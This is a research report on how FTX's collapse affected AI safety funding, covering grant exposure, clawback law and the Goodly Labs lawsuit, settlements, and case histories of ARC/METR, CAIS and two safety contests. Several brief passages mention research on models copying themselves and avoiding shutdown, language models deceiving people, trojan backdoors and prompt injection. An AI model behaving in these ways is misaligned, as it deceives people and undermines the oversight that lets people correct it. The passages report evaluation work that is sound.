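ARC had received $1.25 million from FTX and spent $1,425,170 in 2022, according to its tax filing on Intellispect. The FTX money was equal to 88% of its spending that year, but ARC ended the year with $4.7 million in cash and savings. Without the FTX money, it would still have had nearly $3.5 million, enough for more than two years at the same rate of spending.

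The Alignment Research Center's *Funding from FTX* (2022) reports that ARC hadn't spent most of the grant, had other supporters ready to fill the gap, and intended to return the money. ARC thought the decision about returning money was harder for organisations that had already spent FTX money on projects they would not otherwise have done.

The Future Fund's lists show $2 million for Lightcone Infrastructure, which ran conferences, an office for effective altruist organisations, and LessWrong, an online forum where much AI safety discussion takes place. Lightcone was then a project of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). CFAR's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* reports spending of about $9 million on the project in 2022, so its exposure was only about 22% of that year's spending.

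However, CFAR's finances were less comfortable than ARC's. Its liabilities rose that year from $1.2 million to $21.4 million, against assets of $26.1 million, probably in large part because it bought an inn in Berkeley to expand its research centre. Its total spending also rose, from $3.7 million in 2021 to $10.2 million in 2022. The same $2 million would have been 54% of its 2021 spending, so its apparent exposure depends heavily on which year is used.

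ARC was four times as exposed as Lightcone by this measure but had far more cash relative to what it owed, so exposure alone is a poor guide to how much danger an organization was in.

The table lists the main AI safety recipients. A dash marks a figure missing from these records. If FTX also paid a recipient in other ways, it received more than the amount listed.

| Recipient | FTX money | Purpose | Paid | Yearly budget | Exposure |
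|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS | at least $6.5M | – | May–September 2022 | about $1.1M | about 600% |
| Ought | $5M | Building Elicit | – | – | – |
| Lightcone | $2M | Forum, events, office | – | about $9M | 22% |
| Cornell (Lionel Levine) | $1.5M | Alignment theory | – | – | – |
| ARC | $1.25M | AI safety research | Before November 2022 | $1.4M | 88% |
| ML Safety Scholars | up to $490,000 | Nine-week summer course | – | One-off | Possibly near 100% |
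| AI Safety Camp | $290,000 | Part of two directors' salaries, camp costs | – | – | – |
| AI Impacts | up to $250,000 | Repeating a survey of AI experts | – | – | – |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $50,000 | Competition prizes | – | One-off | Possibly near 100% |
| Adversarial Robustness Prizes | $30,000 | Three prizes for papers | – | One-off | Possibly near 100% |
| Individuals | mostly under $50,000 each | Study and research | – | Often one income | Up to 100% |

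Ought's missing budget is the most serious gap, because Ought received a quarter of the AI money the Fund had committed by June. Its earlier grants give some idea of its size. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* (2020) records a grant of about $1.6 million, following a 2019 grant of $1 million over two years. The FTX regrant was nearly twice the two combined. Unless Ought had grown very quickly, the regrant was worth more than a year's budget, but Ought's potential loss depends on how much of it FTX had paid by November.

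For the Cornell grant, the measure of exposure depends even more on which budget the grant is compared with. The $1.5 million was for Levine, a mathematician, and his students and collaborators to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. It would be a tiny share of the university's budget, but it could have been most of the group's funding for this work. Levine was already a professor, so his students and collaborators had more to lose.

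According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report, at least 20 researchers at top universities had grants of more than $100,000 each, and grants for university-linked projects in all fields totalled more than $13 million. Seven of the AI grants on the July lists, totalling about $4 million, went to university researchers.

One-off projects ran a different risk. ML Safety Scholars was a summer course for up to 100 students that should have been over by November, so its organisers had to worry about repaying money they had spent rather than about cancellation. The two prize schemes were tied to conferences that autumn. One paid for papers on adversarial robustness, a model's resistance to inputs designed to fool it, and the other rewarded methods of detecting hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. CAIS ran the second, so one of the small grants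 in the table depended on the recipient with the largest known exposure.

Many of the grants to individuals were short. Thomas Kwa received $37,500 for three months of AI safety research, and Andi Peng received $42,600 for four months of salary and computing. The Fund had approved both by mid-June, so unless the work started late, it would have ended before FTX failed. Researchers on such grants lost the chance of a renewal, which an exposure figure doesn't include.

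People with longer grants were left waiting for more of their money. Claudia Shi, a doctoral student at Columbia, had $100,000 to pay research assistants over three years. A $200,000 regrant was to support a mathematician for between 18 months and three years. Open Philanthropy later provided $753,162 for the career transition plans of individual grantees affected by the collapse.

### How much went to evaluation and interpretability

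The AI grants in the July lists can be sorted by type of work, though many descriptions are only a sentence long and some grants could fit in two categories.

| Type of work | Grants | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ought's research assistant | 1 | $5.0M | 36% |
| Other technical research | 14 | $3.6M | 26% |
| Training, outreach and support | 10 | $2.0M | 15% |
| Policy, forecasting and risk analysis | 5 | $1.9M | 14% |
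| Evaluation, broadly defined | 4 | $1.2M | 9% |
| Interpretability | 0 | $0 | 0% |

Half of the evaluation money, $600,000, went to Sergey Levine at the University of California, Berkeley, to study how language models combined with reinforcement learning (training by reward) might deceive and persuade people. Another $250,000 paid for prizes for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. These two grants come closest to testing models for dangerous behaviour. The other two were for the Trojan competition and for Daniel Brown at the University of Utah, who received $280,000 to develop ways to check whether an AI system's values match a person's. Counting only the first two grants, evaluation's share falls to about 6%.

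The lists omit ARC, which affects the estimate of evaluation's share. ARC began its evaluation project in 2022 and hired six people for it, but it was also doing theoretical research, and its filing doesn't divide the $1.25 million in FTX money between the two. Counting all of that money as evaluation raises evaluation's share to 16%. Adding CAIS's $6.5 million to the total as well, with none of it counted as evaluation, brings the share back down to 11%. Evaluation was a small part of the Fund's AI giving by any of these counts, but the field was also small, and $1 million or $2 million could pay for a whole team.

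None of the 34 descriptions mentions interpretability. The closest are the Trojan competition and a $100,000 student contest on getting an AI system to report what it knows. The Trojan competition is related because one way to find hidden behaviour is to look inside the network. Five individuals also received a total of $205,000 for research on AI safety or alignment, some of which may have been interpretability. Even counting all of these grants, interpretability's share of the money is under 3%.

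This limits what the loss of Future Fund grants can show about interpretability. Losing the Fund's listed grants is unlikely to explain any slowdown in that research after November 2022, and continued success would be little evidence of whether it could have managed without donors. The grants are a better test of how much university groups, training programmes and people starting out in the field depend on funding.

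### What the Fund thought its money added

Regrants made up 60 of the Future Fund's 76 AI grants. Staff thought they would otherwise have missed most of the Fund's regrants. If they were right, and this was also true of the AI regrants, the Fund's money made the most difference in those 60 grants.

Staff were counting grants, and the dollar figures are less impressive. Ought alone received about 45% of the $11 million in AI regrants, and the Fund would already have known about it, since Open Philanthropy, Beckstead's former employer, had been funding it for years. That leaves at most $6 million for projects the Fund would not have known about.

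Staff seem to have found few AI projects through the open call that they didn't already know about. They learned of several new biosecurity projects, but the one notable AI example they gave was Levine's project at Cornell. Adding his $1.5 million brings the total to perhaps $7.5 million, a little over a third of the Fund's AI money.

Regrantors mattered mainly because they found projects that staff didn't know about. Staff thought they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, without giving any special weight to the regrantor's judgement.

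These judgements are useful because staff made them before the collapse gave anyone a reason to exaggerate or play down the Fund's importance. But they were judging their own programme, and regranting was the method they were most excited about. They had no comparison group and had seen little of the funded work.

They were also answering a narrower question than whether the work depended on FTX, since other donors might have known about these projects. In a comment under the June update, one reader urged people hoping to train for technical AI safety research to apply to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which is supported by donors. According to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, the LTFF's median AI safety grant is $25,000, similar to many of the Future Fund's small regrants. A student who wanted a summer's pay could therefore have applied to the LTFF, but Levine's group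 would have needed a much larger donor.

Some regrantors may have prompted work that FTX never paid for. One told the Fund that the most valuable part of the role was encouraging people to start projects or change careers, even when a different donor was a better fit. The benefits of that encouragement could have outlasted the Fund's money.

The prediction that the best staff-led projects would be funded anyway was reasonable in June, when it meant that another donor would probably step in if the Future Fund declined one good project. It was less reliable in November, when the Future Fund dropped out of every project at once and other donors had to choose among them.

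## Court records: how much money was taken back

A project that had received its whole Future Fund grant by 11 November 2022 could still have to give the money back. FTX's customers were missing more than $8 billion, and some of that money had gone to charity. By March 2024 the FTX estate had collected about $70 million from non-profits of all kinds. More than a third apparently came from two effective altruist charities.

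### What the estate can demand

A company that is about to fail may pay the creditors it likes and leave nothing for the rest. Bankruptcy law therefore lets the estate cancel some payments made shortly before the bankruptcy filing, which lawyers call preferences. Under the US Code (2024), the estate can do this only if the company was insolvent when it paid, the payment was for a debt it already owed, and it paid within 90 days before the filing. The limit is a year if the creditor was an insider, such as a director, according to the Department of Justice's *Civil Resource Manual 58. Avoidance Powers*.

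FTX's 90-day preference period began on 13 August 2022. But the preference rule doesn't fit donations well, because a donor usually owes a charity nothing before making a gift. An instalment of a grant that FTX had promised in a binding contract might count as payment of a debt, but a gift made without any prior commitment would not.

The law on fraudulent transfers was a bigger threat to grantees, since it covers gifts and goes back further. The federal version, *Fraudulent transfers and obligations* in the US Code, lets the estate cancel transfers made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing. For FTX, those two years began on 11 November 2020, three months before the FTX Foundation existed, so every grant the Future Fund paid fell within that period. The estate can also sue under state law, which often goes back four years.

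A transfer can be legally "fraudulent" even if the recipient did nothing wrong. To prove actual fraud, the estate must show that the donor meant to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors. It can prove constructive fraud without showing that anyone meant harm, as long as the donor was insolvent and received less than reasonably equivalent value in return. An insolvent company that gives a research group $100,000 gets nothing it could sell to pay its debts, so almost any large gift from such a company qualifies as constructive fraud.

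| Claim | Earliest FTX payment covered | What the estate must show |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | 13 August 2022 | The company was insolvent and paid a creditor for an earlier debt |
| Constructive fraud | 11 November 2020, or earlier under state law | The company was insolvent and received too little in return |
| Actual fraud | 11 November 2020, or earlier under state law | The company meant to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors |

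A recipient that acted in good faith has a defence against the two fraud claims, but only up to the value it gave in return. A shop that sold FTX $100,000 of computers at a fair price could keep the $100,000. A charity that spent a $100,000 grant on excellent research gave FTX's creditors nothing they could use, so its good faith doesn't protect it.

Spending the money doesn't protect a recipient either. The estate can recover the property or its value from the recipient, according to SBLI, a bankruptcy law institute. A charity that has spent its grant therefore owes the same sum from its other assets. The law is meant to protect creditors, who have lost the same amount whether the recipient spent the money or saved it.

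Congress made an exception for charities. A gift of up to 15% of the donor's gross annual income is safe from a claim of constructive fraud, and so is a larger gift if it fits the donor's usual giving. This often lets a church keep a bankrupt parishioner's weekly donations. But under the US Code's definition of a charitable contribution, the donor must be a natural person, not a company, so an AI safety group couldn't use the exception to keep money from Alameda. The exception also doesn't protect against a claim of actual fraud.

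### The Goodly Labs case

The Goodly Institute, an American non-profit known as Goodly Labs, received $500,000 of FTX money on 8 March 2022 and $185,000 on 17 October. The technology writer Molly White reports in *Not just one bad apple* that the grants were for AI tools to help people make decisions. The FTX estate sued to recover both payments on 8 November 2024, and the FTX Recovery Trust later took over the case.

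The first payment came 248 days before the bankruptcy and the second 25 days before it, so the preference rule could have covered at most the second. Instead of using that rule, the estate claimed that both payments were actual and constructive fraud under federal and Delaware law, and added a claim for unjust enrichment.

Goodly asked the court to dismiss the case. At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would be enough to support its claims. On 27 February 2026, Chief Judge Karen Owens of the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware let the fraudulent-transfer claims proceed and dismissed the unjust-enrichment claim (*Memorandum Order Regarding Defendant's Motion to Dismiss the Complaint*).

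Goodly's main argument was that the money had come from the FTX Foundation, by then called FTX Philanthropy, which had never filed for bankruptcy. A federal appeals court had held in 2020 that a transfer by a company outside the bankruptcy creates no liability for fraudulent transfer. Other grantees had noticed much earlier that the foundation was outside the bankruptcy. In the December 2022 online discussion *Process for returning FTX funds announced*, one commenter thought it might be premature to repay foundation money through the bankrupt companies.

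Owens found that the estate had alleged enough to get past this objection. According to the complaint, Bankman-Fried and his colleagues controlled both the foundation and the bankrupt companies, funded the foundation's gifts mainly with a mixture of company money and customer deposits, and moved the money through the foundation to Goodly on the same day. If so, each payment was a single transfer from the bankrupt companies. The foundation could also count as their alter ego, so the court would ignore its separate legal existence.

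This part of the ruling also matters for the Future Fund's grantees, because the fund was part of the same foundation. If the argument succeeds at trial, few of them could expect to keep their money by pointing out that the foundation itself never went bankrupt. But the route of each payment is a question of fact, and even in Goodly's case, Owens thought it unclear whether the March payment had come directly from a bankrupt company's account.

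Goodly also argued that nothing connected its grants to the fraud. The estate answered that donations made Bankman-Fried and his colleagues look good. Owens found this sufficient, reasoning that a good reputation helped them hide the fraud and attract investment, which they hoped would fill the hole in FTX's accounts. This reasoning would apply to almost any donation that made Bankman-Fried look generous, whether the recipient tested AI models or bought mosquito nets. Owens accepted that charitable gifts can serve a legitimate business purpose, but saw nothing in the complaint to suggest that these had.

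The constructive fraud claims may be easier for the trust to prove, since it wouldn't have to establish anyone's motives. In its motion, Goodly challenged those claims only by disputing whose money it was.

The unjust-enrichment claim failed because the estate had alleged nothing to suggest that Goodly knew of the fraud or did anything wrong. Such a claim usually requires some wrongdoing or mistake by the recipient, or a close enough connection with the wrongdoer. Goodly's apparent innocence did not affect the other claims for the $685,000. Owens dismissed the unjust-enrichment claim without prejudice and gave the trust 30 days to ask for permission to amend it.

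The trust therefore still has to prove its allegations against Goodly, and Goodly can still dispute them. No later ruling or settlement seems to have become public, and the suit may never reach a judgment. In June 2026 the trust dropped a far larger claim, for $1.15 billion, against a Bitcoin mining company, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Trust Drops $1.15 Billion Lawsuit Against Genesis Digital* (2026).

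The trust had lost another dispute over charity in the same court five weeks before the Goodly ruling. Ross Rheingans-Yoo, who had worked on FTX's charitable giving, wanted $650,000 of his bonus to go to 1Day Sooner, a non-profit with ties to effective altruism. Sullivan (2026) reported in *FTX Trust Hit With Sanctions After Ch. 11 Donation Fight Loss* that the judge said the trust's efforts to stop him had harmed everyone involved. The trust appealed, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee's Donation of Bonus Pay* (2026). The case offers grantees little reassurance, though, because Rheingans-Yoo was a creditor giving away pay he claimed, while grantees had received gifts from FTX itself.

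### How much the estate collected

The best totals come from Robert Cleary, the examiner whom the bankruptcy court appointed in 2024 to review the investigations into FTX. The FTX Examiner (2024) reported that the estate's lawyers had given him a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations. The lawyers had contacted over 300 non-profits, which together had received more than $200 million, and had collected about $70 million from over 50 of them without suing.

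These figures imply that the estate had recovered at most 35% of the money it was asking about, from roughly one in six of the organisations it had contacted. The average repayment was about $1.4 million or a little less. The figures run to mid-March 2024 and cover every kind of charity, including universities and museums, so they don't show how much came from AI safety groups.

The lawyers started with the largest donations and worked down. They negotiated at length with recipients, partly to establish that the money had come from FTX. When an organisation was less cooperative, they used a bankruptcy procedure that lets an estate demand documents and testimony. In one case they asked the court to enforce the demand, perhaps against CAIS, which FTX had moved to subpoena in 2023. Nardello, an investigations firm they worked with, wrote memoranda on CFAR and the Centre for Effective Altruism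 in August 2023.

Lawsuits against non-profits mostly came later. The estate sued CFAR and Lightcone on 13 May 2024, according to PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). That November it filed more than thirty suits of various kinds within a few days, because a legal deadline was approaching. An estate normally has two years from the bankruptcy filing to bring such claims, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *The Trustee's Power to Avoid Fraudulent Transfers*. FTX's two years ended on 11 November 2024, three days after the estate sued Goodly.

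The other defendants White lists include Nonlinear, an AI safety group that had received about $570,000, and SecureBio, a pandemic prevention group that had received $1.2 million. Manifold Markets had received $508,000 for a program that let users of its prediction markets turn play money into real donations. Together with Goodly's $685,000, these claims total about $3 million, far less than the $70 million the estate had already collected by asking. Still, $570,000 could be a large part of a small charity's budget.

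White writes that the lawsuits show how FTX wasted charitable money on Bankman-Fried's friends, and she quotes the estate's complaint that few of the foundation's donations directly benefited the needy. The estate had an obvious interest in describing the grants this way. Direct benefit to the needy is also a poor test of AI safety grants, since research meant to prevent a future disaster wouldn't meet it even if the research succeeded.

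### Three settlements

The largest known repayment came from Effective Ventures, two charities, one British and one American, that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and several other projects. Its *EV updates*, from December 2023, reports that the charities had paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

The American charity paid $22.54 million of this and the British one about $4.25 million. The sum was manageable for the British charity, at least. Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform's estate* (2024) gives the charity's spending for the year to June 2022 as £37.5 million, so the repayment of about £3.4 million was 9% of that year's spending.

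As part of the deal, the estate let the American charity keep about $2.7 million in older gifts from 2018 and 2019. A commenter on *Habryka's Quick takes* thought the charity had good defences for the 2018 gifts, which were more than four years old when FTX went bankrupt. It would also have been harder to show that Alameda was already insolvent in 2018. The same commenter guessed that the charity had no workable defence for the 2022 gifts and settled for that reason.

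Most of the American charity's share was for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview Philanthropy, with $2.5 million for the Atlas Fellowship and about $750,000 each for Giving What We Can and the Long-Term Future Fund. If the last three received about $4 million in all, at most $22.8 million of the total was for the Centre and Longview. The Future Fund had promised those two about $29 million by June 2022, so at least $6 million of their grants either never arrived or arrived by some other route.

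The repayment didn't come out of the projects' budgets. Effective Ventures said all of it was either FTX's own money or money whose original donors knew about and supported this use. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was paying. An Effective Ventures representative replied that no project would have to contribute further funds, and another commenter added that the Atlas Fellowship would have no shortfall. But donors who paid for the settlement could no longer spend that money elsewhere, so some projects that had never taken FTX money may have lost funding, though nobody can identify which ones.

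On the same day, Effective Ventures announced that all its projects would become independent organisations over the next year or two. It said the events of 2022 had made the drawbacks of housing so many projects in one place more obvious. Two charities had received the money for all these projects, so a claim against either charity concerned every project it housed. This effect of the collapse wouldn't show up in any count of papers or closures.

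The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) helps university research groups that work on existential risks, including risks from AI. It also went through settlement proceedings over returning its FTX money. BERI's announcement on the EA Forum doesn't give the terms, so the cost to the groups it supports is unknown.

GiveWell, which recommends charities that mostly work on health in poor countries, did better than Effective Ventures. FTX had given money to the New Ventures Fund, which passed $1.5 million of it to GiveWell. GiveWell sent all $1.5 million to its recommended charities in May 2022. The estate proposed that GiveWell and the New Ventures Fund each repay half, less their legal and administrative costs, and GiveWell returned $625,000 in May 2024.

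| Organisation | FTX money at issue | Repaid | Share | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures | $26.8M | $26.8M | 100% | By December 2023 |
| GiveWell | $1.5M | $625,000 | 42% | May 2024 |

GiveWell had none of the grant left, and its share of the claim was $750,000, so the deduction for costs saved it $125,000. It paid from funds that donors had not earmarked. In return, the charities that had spent the money were protected from further claims.

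Effective Ventures' American charity had also passed on some of its FTX money. When the estate's lawyers asked the court to approve that settlement, they said that suing the many smaller recipients would have cost too much and that these recipients might have had additional defences. Bankruptcy law gives some protection to later recipients who took the money in good faith, gave value for it and didn't know that the original transfer could be reversed. It isn't clear how often a research grant would qualify. But a student with a small grant was clearly better off if the money had come through a large charity that could settle for the whole amount.

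### Small grants and demand letters

The estate's lawyers concluded that the smallest donations weren't worth pursuing because doing so would probably cost more than they recovered. At $1,000 an hour, 50 hours of a lawyer's time costs as much as a $50,000 grant. The Future Fund's 119 grants under $50,000 in June 2022 totaled about $2 million, less than 3% of what the estate had collected from non-profits by March 2024.

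However, the examiner's report doesn't give the cutoff the lawyers used, and many people with grants under $50,000 received letters, which cost almost nothing to send, asking for the money back. A lawyer reading the report in May 2024 might have told a client with a $20,000 grant that a lawsuit was unlikely, but the client would still have had to decide whether to pay.

That decision was harder for an individual than for a charity. Someone who had lived on a grant for six months had no unspent balance to return and no other donor to ask. In the December 2022 discussion of the repayment process, one commenter suspected that individuals who had paid self-employment tax on a grant might not get the tax back if they repaid the grant in a later year, and urged them to see a tax lawyer soon.

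### Two shocks, about a year apart

New grants and unpaid instalments stopped within days of the bankruptcy, but requests for repayment came more slowly. Western University in Canada said in November 2022 that it had received no claims over its FTX funding, according to Brownell (2023). In December the estate invited recipients to come forward. In February 2023 it wrote to politicians and other recipients asking them to return the money by the end of the month.

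Most of the known repayments came even later. Stanford University said in September 2023 that it would return its gifts (Pollard and Randles, 2023), and the estate put these at more than $5.5 million. Effective Ventures announced its settlement that December. CarbonPlan, a climate research group, received its first demand at the end of the same month, more than a year after the collapse, when it had already spent much of the money (CarbonPlan, 2024). GiveWell paid in May 2024, and Goodly was still in court in 2026.

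Projects that lost promised money were therefore hit earlier than projects that had to repay grants. A group waiting for an instalment in November 2022 had to cut its plans or find another donor almost at once, while a group that had received all its money could carry on for months and perhaps negotiate. By the time it had to pay, ChatGPT had been out for about a year and interest in AI safety had grown. Other things being equal, repaying a grant should have been easier to survive than losing a promised one.

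This also limits the most promising comparison in the FTX case, between grantees who had received all their money and grantees who were still waiting. The comparison is fairly clean for the first few months. From 2023 onwards, some of the fully paid grantees were losing money too, so a study that ran to the end of 2024 could easily find no difference because both groups had lost funding.

Grantees feared clawbacks long before any happened. Some university researchers were trying to repay their grants before anyone could order them to, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of the Reuters report. The Alignment Research Center set its $1.25 million aside from the start. A group like this effectively took the loss in November 2022, almost regardless of when it eventually paid, while a group that kept spending would have felt the loss only when it had to pay. The date of the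 second shock therefore depended partly on how cautious each grantee was, which court records can't show.

### Whether clawbacks closed any projects

No AI safety project appears to have closed because of a clawback. Effective Ventures, which made by far the largest known repayment, protected its projects' budgets. Nothing in BERI's announcement about its settlement proceedings suggested that it was closing. The estate also had little reason to bankrupt a charity, because it would then have recovered less money.

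The evidence is much better for large organisations than for small ones, because the estate had to put only its larger settlements on the public court record. For example, a student who gave up research to repay $15,000 would not appear in the court records.

Clawbacks could also slow a project without closing it. Money that a group holds back in case of a lawsuit can't pay a researcher's salary. If a director spends three months on lawyers' letters, the project loses that time even if the estate eventually gives up. Goodly has had to defend itself for two years over $685,000.

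## Case histories: evaluation projects

A project can survive a clawback or a lost grant and still do less than it would have with secure funding, or do it later. Evaluation is a good place to look for such losses because the field was so young in November 2022. Four projects that had received or been promised FTX money are documented well enough to trace: the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and two contests, the Inverse Scaling Prize and the Trojan Detection Challenge. All four survived the collapse, though for quite different reasons.

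### The Alignment Research Center and METR

Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, started ARC in 2021 to work on the theory of alignment. In 2022 ARC hired Beth Barnes, who built a team there to test language models for dangerous abilities. ARC received $1.25 million from FTX the same year, and the team was less than a year old when FTX failed that November.

OpenAI gave ARC's evaluation team early access to GPT-4, and the team tested whether the model could make money, copy itself onto other computers and avoid being shut down. The early versions could not. OpenAI published this finding when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, four months after FTX's bankruptcy. In September 2023 ARC announced that the team would become a separate organisation, which was named METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Nothing in these dates suggests that the loss of FTX's money interrupted the work.

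It is unclear whether FTX meant any of its grant for evaluations. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) described the money only as a grant from the FTX Foundation. But even if the whole grant had been for Barnes's team, ARC had enough savings to repay FTX and keep paying her staff.

ARC decided to return its $1.25 million grant because it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, whatever the law required. By 2024 it had paid the grant back, less legal and administrative expenses.

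METR's later funding was much larger than ARC's FTX grant. In October 2024, METR announced in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* about $17 million from a group of donors who choose projects together. This was METR's share of roughly $38 million for Canary, a joint project with the research institute RAND to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, a summary of METR's 2024 tax filing, puts METR's spending that year at $8.2 million, a rate at which the whole FTX grant would have lasted about eight weeks.

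ARC's evaluation work therefore counts as "unaffected". FTX's $1.25 million could have led ARC to hire sooner before November. But ARC would have ended 2022 with nearly $3.5 million without that money, so it is hard to believe that the team existed because of FTX.

That conclusion applies to one donor, but METR still depended heavily on donations. Contributions made up 99.7% of its $13.6 million revenue in 2024, and it earned nothing from selling services. If all its donors, including the Audacious Project's, had failed at once, METR would have had to rely on its net assets of $5.4 million, enough for about eight months of spending.

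### The Center for AI Safety

CAIS is a much harder case because FTX supplied nearly all its revenue in 2022. Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety*, another summary of tax records, gives the charity's total revenue that year as $6,660,060, of which FTX's $6.5 million was about 98%. FTX had paid all of this before the bankruptcy, so the danger was that the estate would take it back.

According to the FTX estate's court filing, which PYMNTS quotes, CAIS refused to give a voluntary account of what it had received. A phone call on 22 August 2023 and emails in early October didn't settle the matter, and CAIS didn't reply to a formal request on 10 October. On 25 October the estate went to the bankruptcy court to demand documents and information. This is only the estate's side, and PYMNTS had no response from CAIS when it published.

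There seems to be no public record of a ruling on the request, a lawsuit against CAIS or a settlement with it. The estate's deadline to sue passed in November 2024. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, an EA Forum post, explains that grantees whom the estate had not sued by then should be safe, unless they had signed a tolling agreement, which suspends the deadline. Demand letters and negotiations don't extend it. So CAIS may have repaid some or all of the money privately, signed a tolling agreement, or kept the money.

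If CAIS kept the $6.5 million, it never lost its FTX funding, so its later success isn't evidence that it would have managed without FTX. If it repaid everything, it survived the loss of what had been nearly all its income, though with help from other donors.

Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, gave CAIS $5.16 million and then about $4.03 million, together 1.4 times what FTX had paid. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc* dates both grants to 2023 and lists $13 million from nine grantmakers over 2023 and 2024, including $333,333 from OpenAI's foundation. By the time the estate went to court in October 2023, CAIS was probably much better able to repay than it had been at the end of 2022.

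The other major supporter was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who finances most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a process for recommending grants. Its published list includes these grants from Tallinn to CAIS and to its Action Fund, a separate organisation that promotes AI policy in the US:

| Grant round | CAIS | CAIS Action Fund |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, second half | $909,000 | $420,000 |
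| 2024 | $2,446,000 | $2,621,000 |
| 2025 | $289,000 | $772,000 |
| 2026 | $135,000 | – |

The 2024 figures combine the main round with grants that a smaller committee recommended, and the 2026 figure leaves out $357,000 that the fund lists separately. The grants in the table add up to about $7.6 million, again more than FTX had paid. Some of this money also appears in the figures from tax records. Cause IQ lists a grant of exactly $909,000 from another charity, Founders Pledge, which is probably Tallinn's 2023 grant passing through an intermediary, so adding up the different databases would count it twice.

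With the money, CAIS published a one-sentence statement in May 2023, signed by the heads of several AI companies, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It later built tests of AI models with Scale AI and others, including a 2024 set of questions on knowledge useful for making weapons and a very hard general exam in 2025. The Action Fund's revenue grew from about $0.7 million in 2023 to $3.6 million in 2024, according to Siviq, a site that summarises charities' filings.

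FTX's money arguably drove this work rather than just accelerating it, because CAIS had almost no other income in its first year. A new charity with $158,500 could have paid perhaps one or two people, and what CAIS did with FTX's money may have impressed some of its later donors. The 2022 philosophy fellowship would have been especially difficult to run for free.

However, CAIS existed before the first known FTX payment, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, already had a strong record in machine learning research. Without FTX, he would very likely have carried on with much of the technical work at a university or a company. Good Ventures also later gave CAIS more money than FTX had. It was funding an existing organisation, and ChatGPT had probably made the subject more attractive by then, so its grants don't prove that it would have backed CAIS in spring 2022. They do make it likely that someone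 would eventually have funded something similar. The best verdict is that FTX "accelerated" CAIS, probably substantially. Without FTX, CAIS would have started smaller and might have lost a year.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Language models generally improve as developers make them larger and train them on more text. The Inverse Scaling Prize offered money for tasks on which larger models do worse. Such tasks are relevant to safety because they may reveal bad behaviour that training encourages and that would get worse as models otherwise improve. *Announcing The Inverse Scaling Prize*, a notice from the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), names the Future Fund as the source of the prize pool of up to $250,000.

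The contest ran from 27 June to 27 October 2022. Each entrant wrote a test with at least 300 questions and showed how OpenAI's GPT-3 models of different sizes did on it. The organisers, a team based at New York University, then ran the test on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by finding a quirk of the public ones. They also paid contractors to check the answers, because an entrant could otherwise have produced inverse scaling by marking right answers wrong.

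*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the results of the contest, which drew 99 submissions over two rounds. Eleven of them won third prizes of $5,000 each. One winning test told the model to treat π as 462 and then asked for its first digit. Larger models were more likely to answer 3, apparently because they had learned the usual value too well to set it aside. Another winning test covered prompt injection, in which a model wrongly obeys an instruction contained in text it is supposed to process.

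The results were useful partly because some of the trends didn't last. When Google researchers tried four of the first-round tests on larger models, performance on two of them fell with size and then recovered. On prompt injection, models improved with size at first and then got worse. Evaluators therefore can't safely assume that a trend among small models will keep even the same direction in larger ones.

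No entry met the standard for the five $20,000 second prizes or the $100,000 grand prize, so the organisers owed at most $55,000. FTX filed for bankruptcy fifteen days after the final deadline, when most entrants had not yet heard whether they had won. Open Philanthropy gave $49,500 to FAR AI, a safety research non-profit, to support the prize. In March 2023 the organisers announced that Open Philanthropy had funded the prize pool.

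The grant was $5,500 less than eleven full prizes would have cost, but some winners may have been ineligible for the money. In *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), the organisers promised cash only to "winners eligible for prize money". The grant may have covered nine prizes plus 10% for administration, which would come to exactly $49,500, but this is a guess. There is no public list of payments, but the winners were very probably paid.

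The collapse therefore did not affect the contest. The organisers finished judging, released the winning tests and published the paper. They had planned only two rounds, so the apparent lack of a later edition isn't evidence of damage. One of the lead organisers, Ian McKenzie, has built evaluations of frontier models at OpenAI, according to his FAR.AI profile.

It is impossible to determine whether FTX's offer caused the entries. The advertised $250,000 must have attracted some people, but winners could also become co-authors of the paper, and researchers had already found a few examples of inverse scaling without any prize. The case is unusual because FTX may have influenced the work without paying for any of the prizes. For four months, entrants had no reason to doubt FTX's promise, so it was as strong an incentive as money already set aside.

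### The Trojan Detection Challenge

The Trojan Detection Challenge had almost the same history. A trojan is hidden behaviour trained into a neural network, which acts normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. CAIS and its academic partners asked entrants to tell networks with trojans from clean ones. In other tracks, entrants worked out what a trojan did, reconstructed its trigger or built trojans that were harder to find.

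The Future Fund had approved $50,000 for the prizes. The competition's page, *Prizes*, offered up to $10,000 for first place in a track. *Trojan Detection Challenge*, the CodaLab site where entrants submitted their detectors, lists the detection track as closing on 5 November 2022, six days before the bankruptcy. The contest was still going ahead as planned while FTX was collapsing. On 8 November, the day FTX stopped withdrawals, co-organiser Mantas Mazeika posted *Competition workshop information and free registrations* (mmazeika, 2022), telling entrants that the winners would be announced at an online workshop in December. He fixed a broken registration form the next day.

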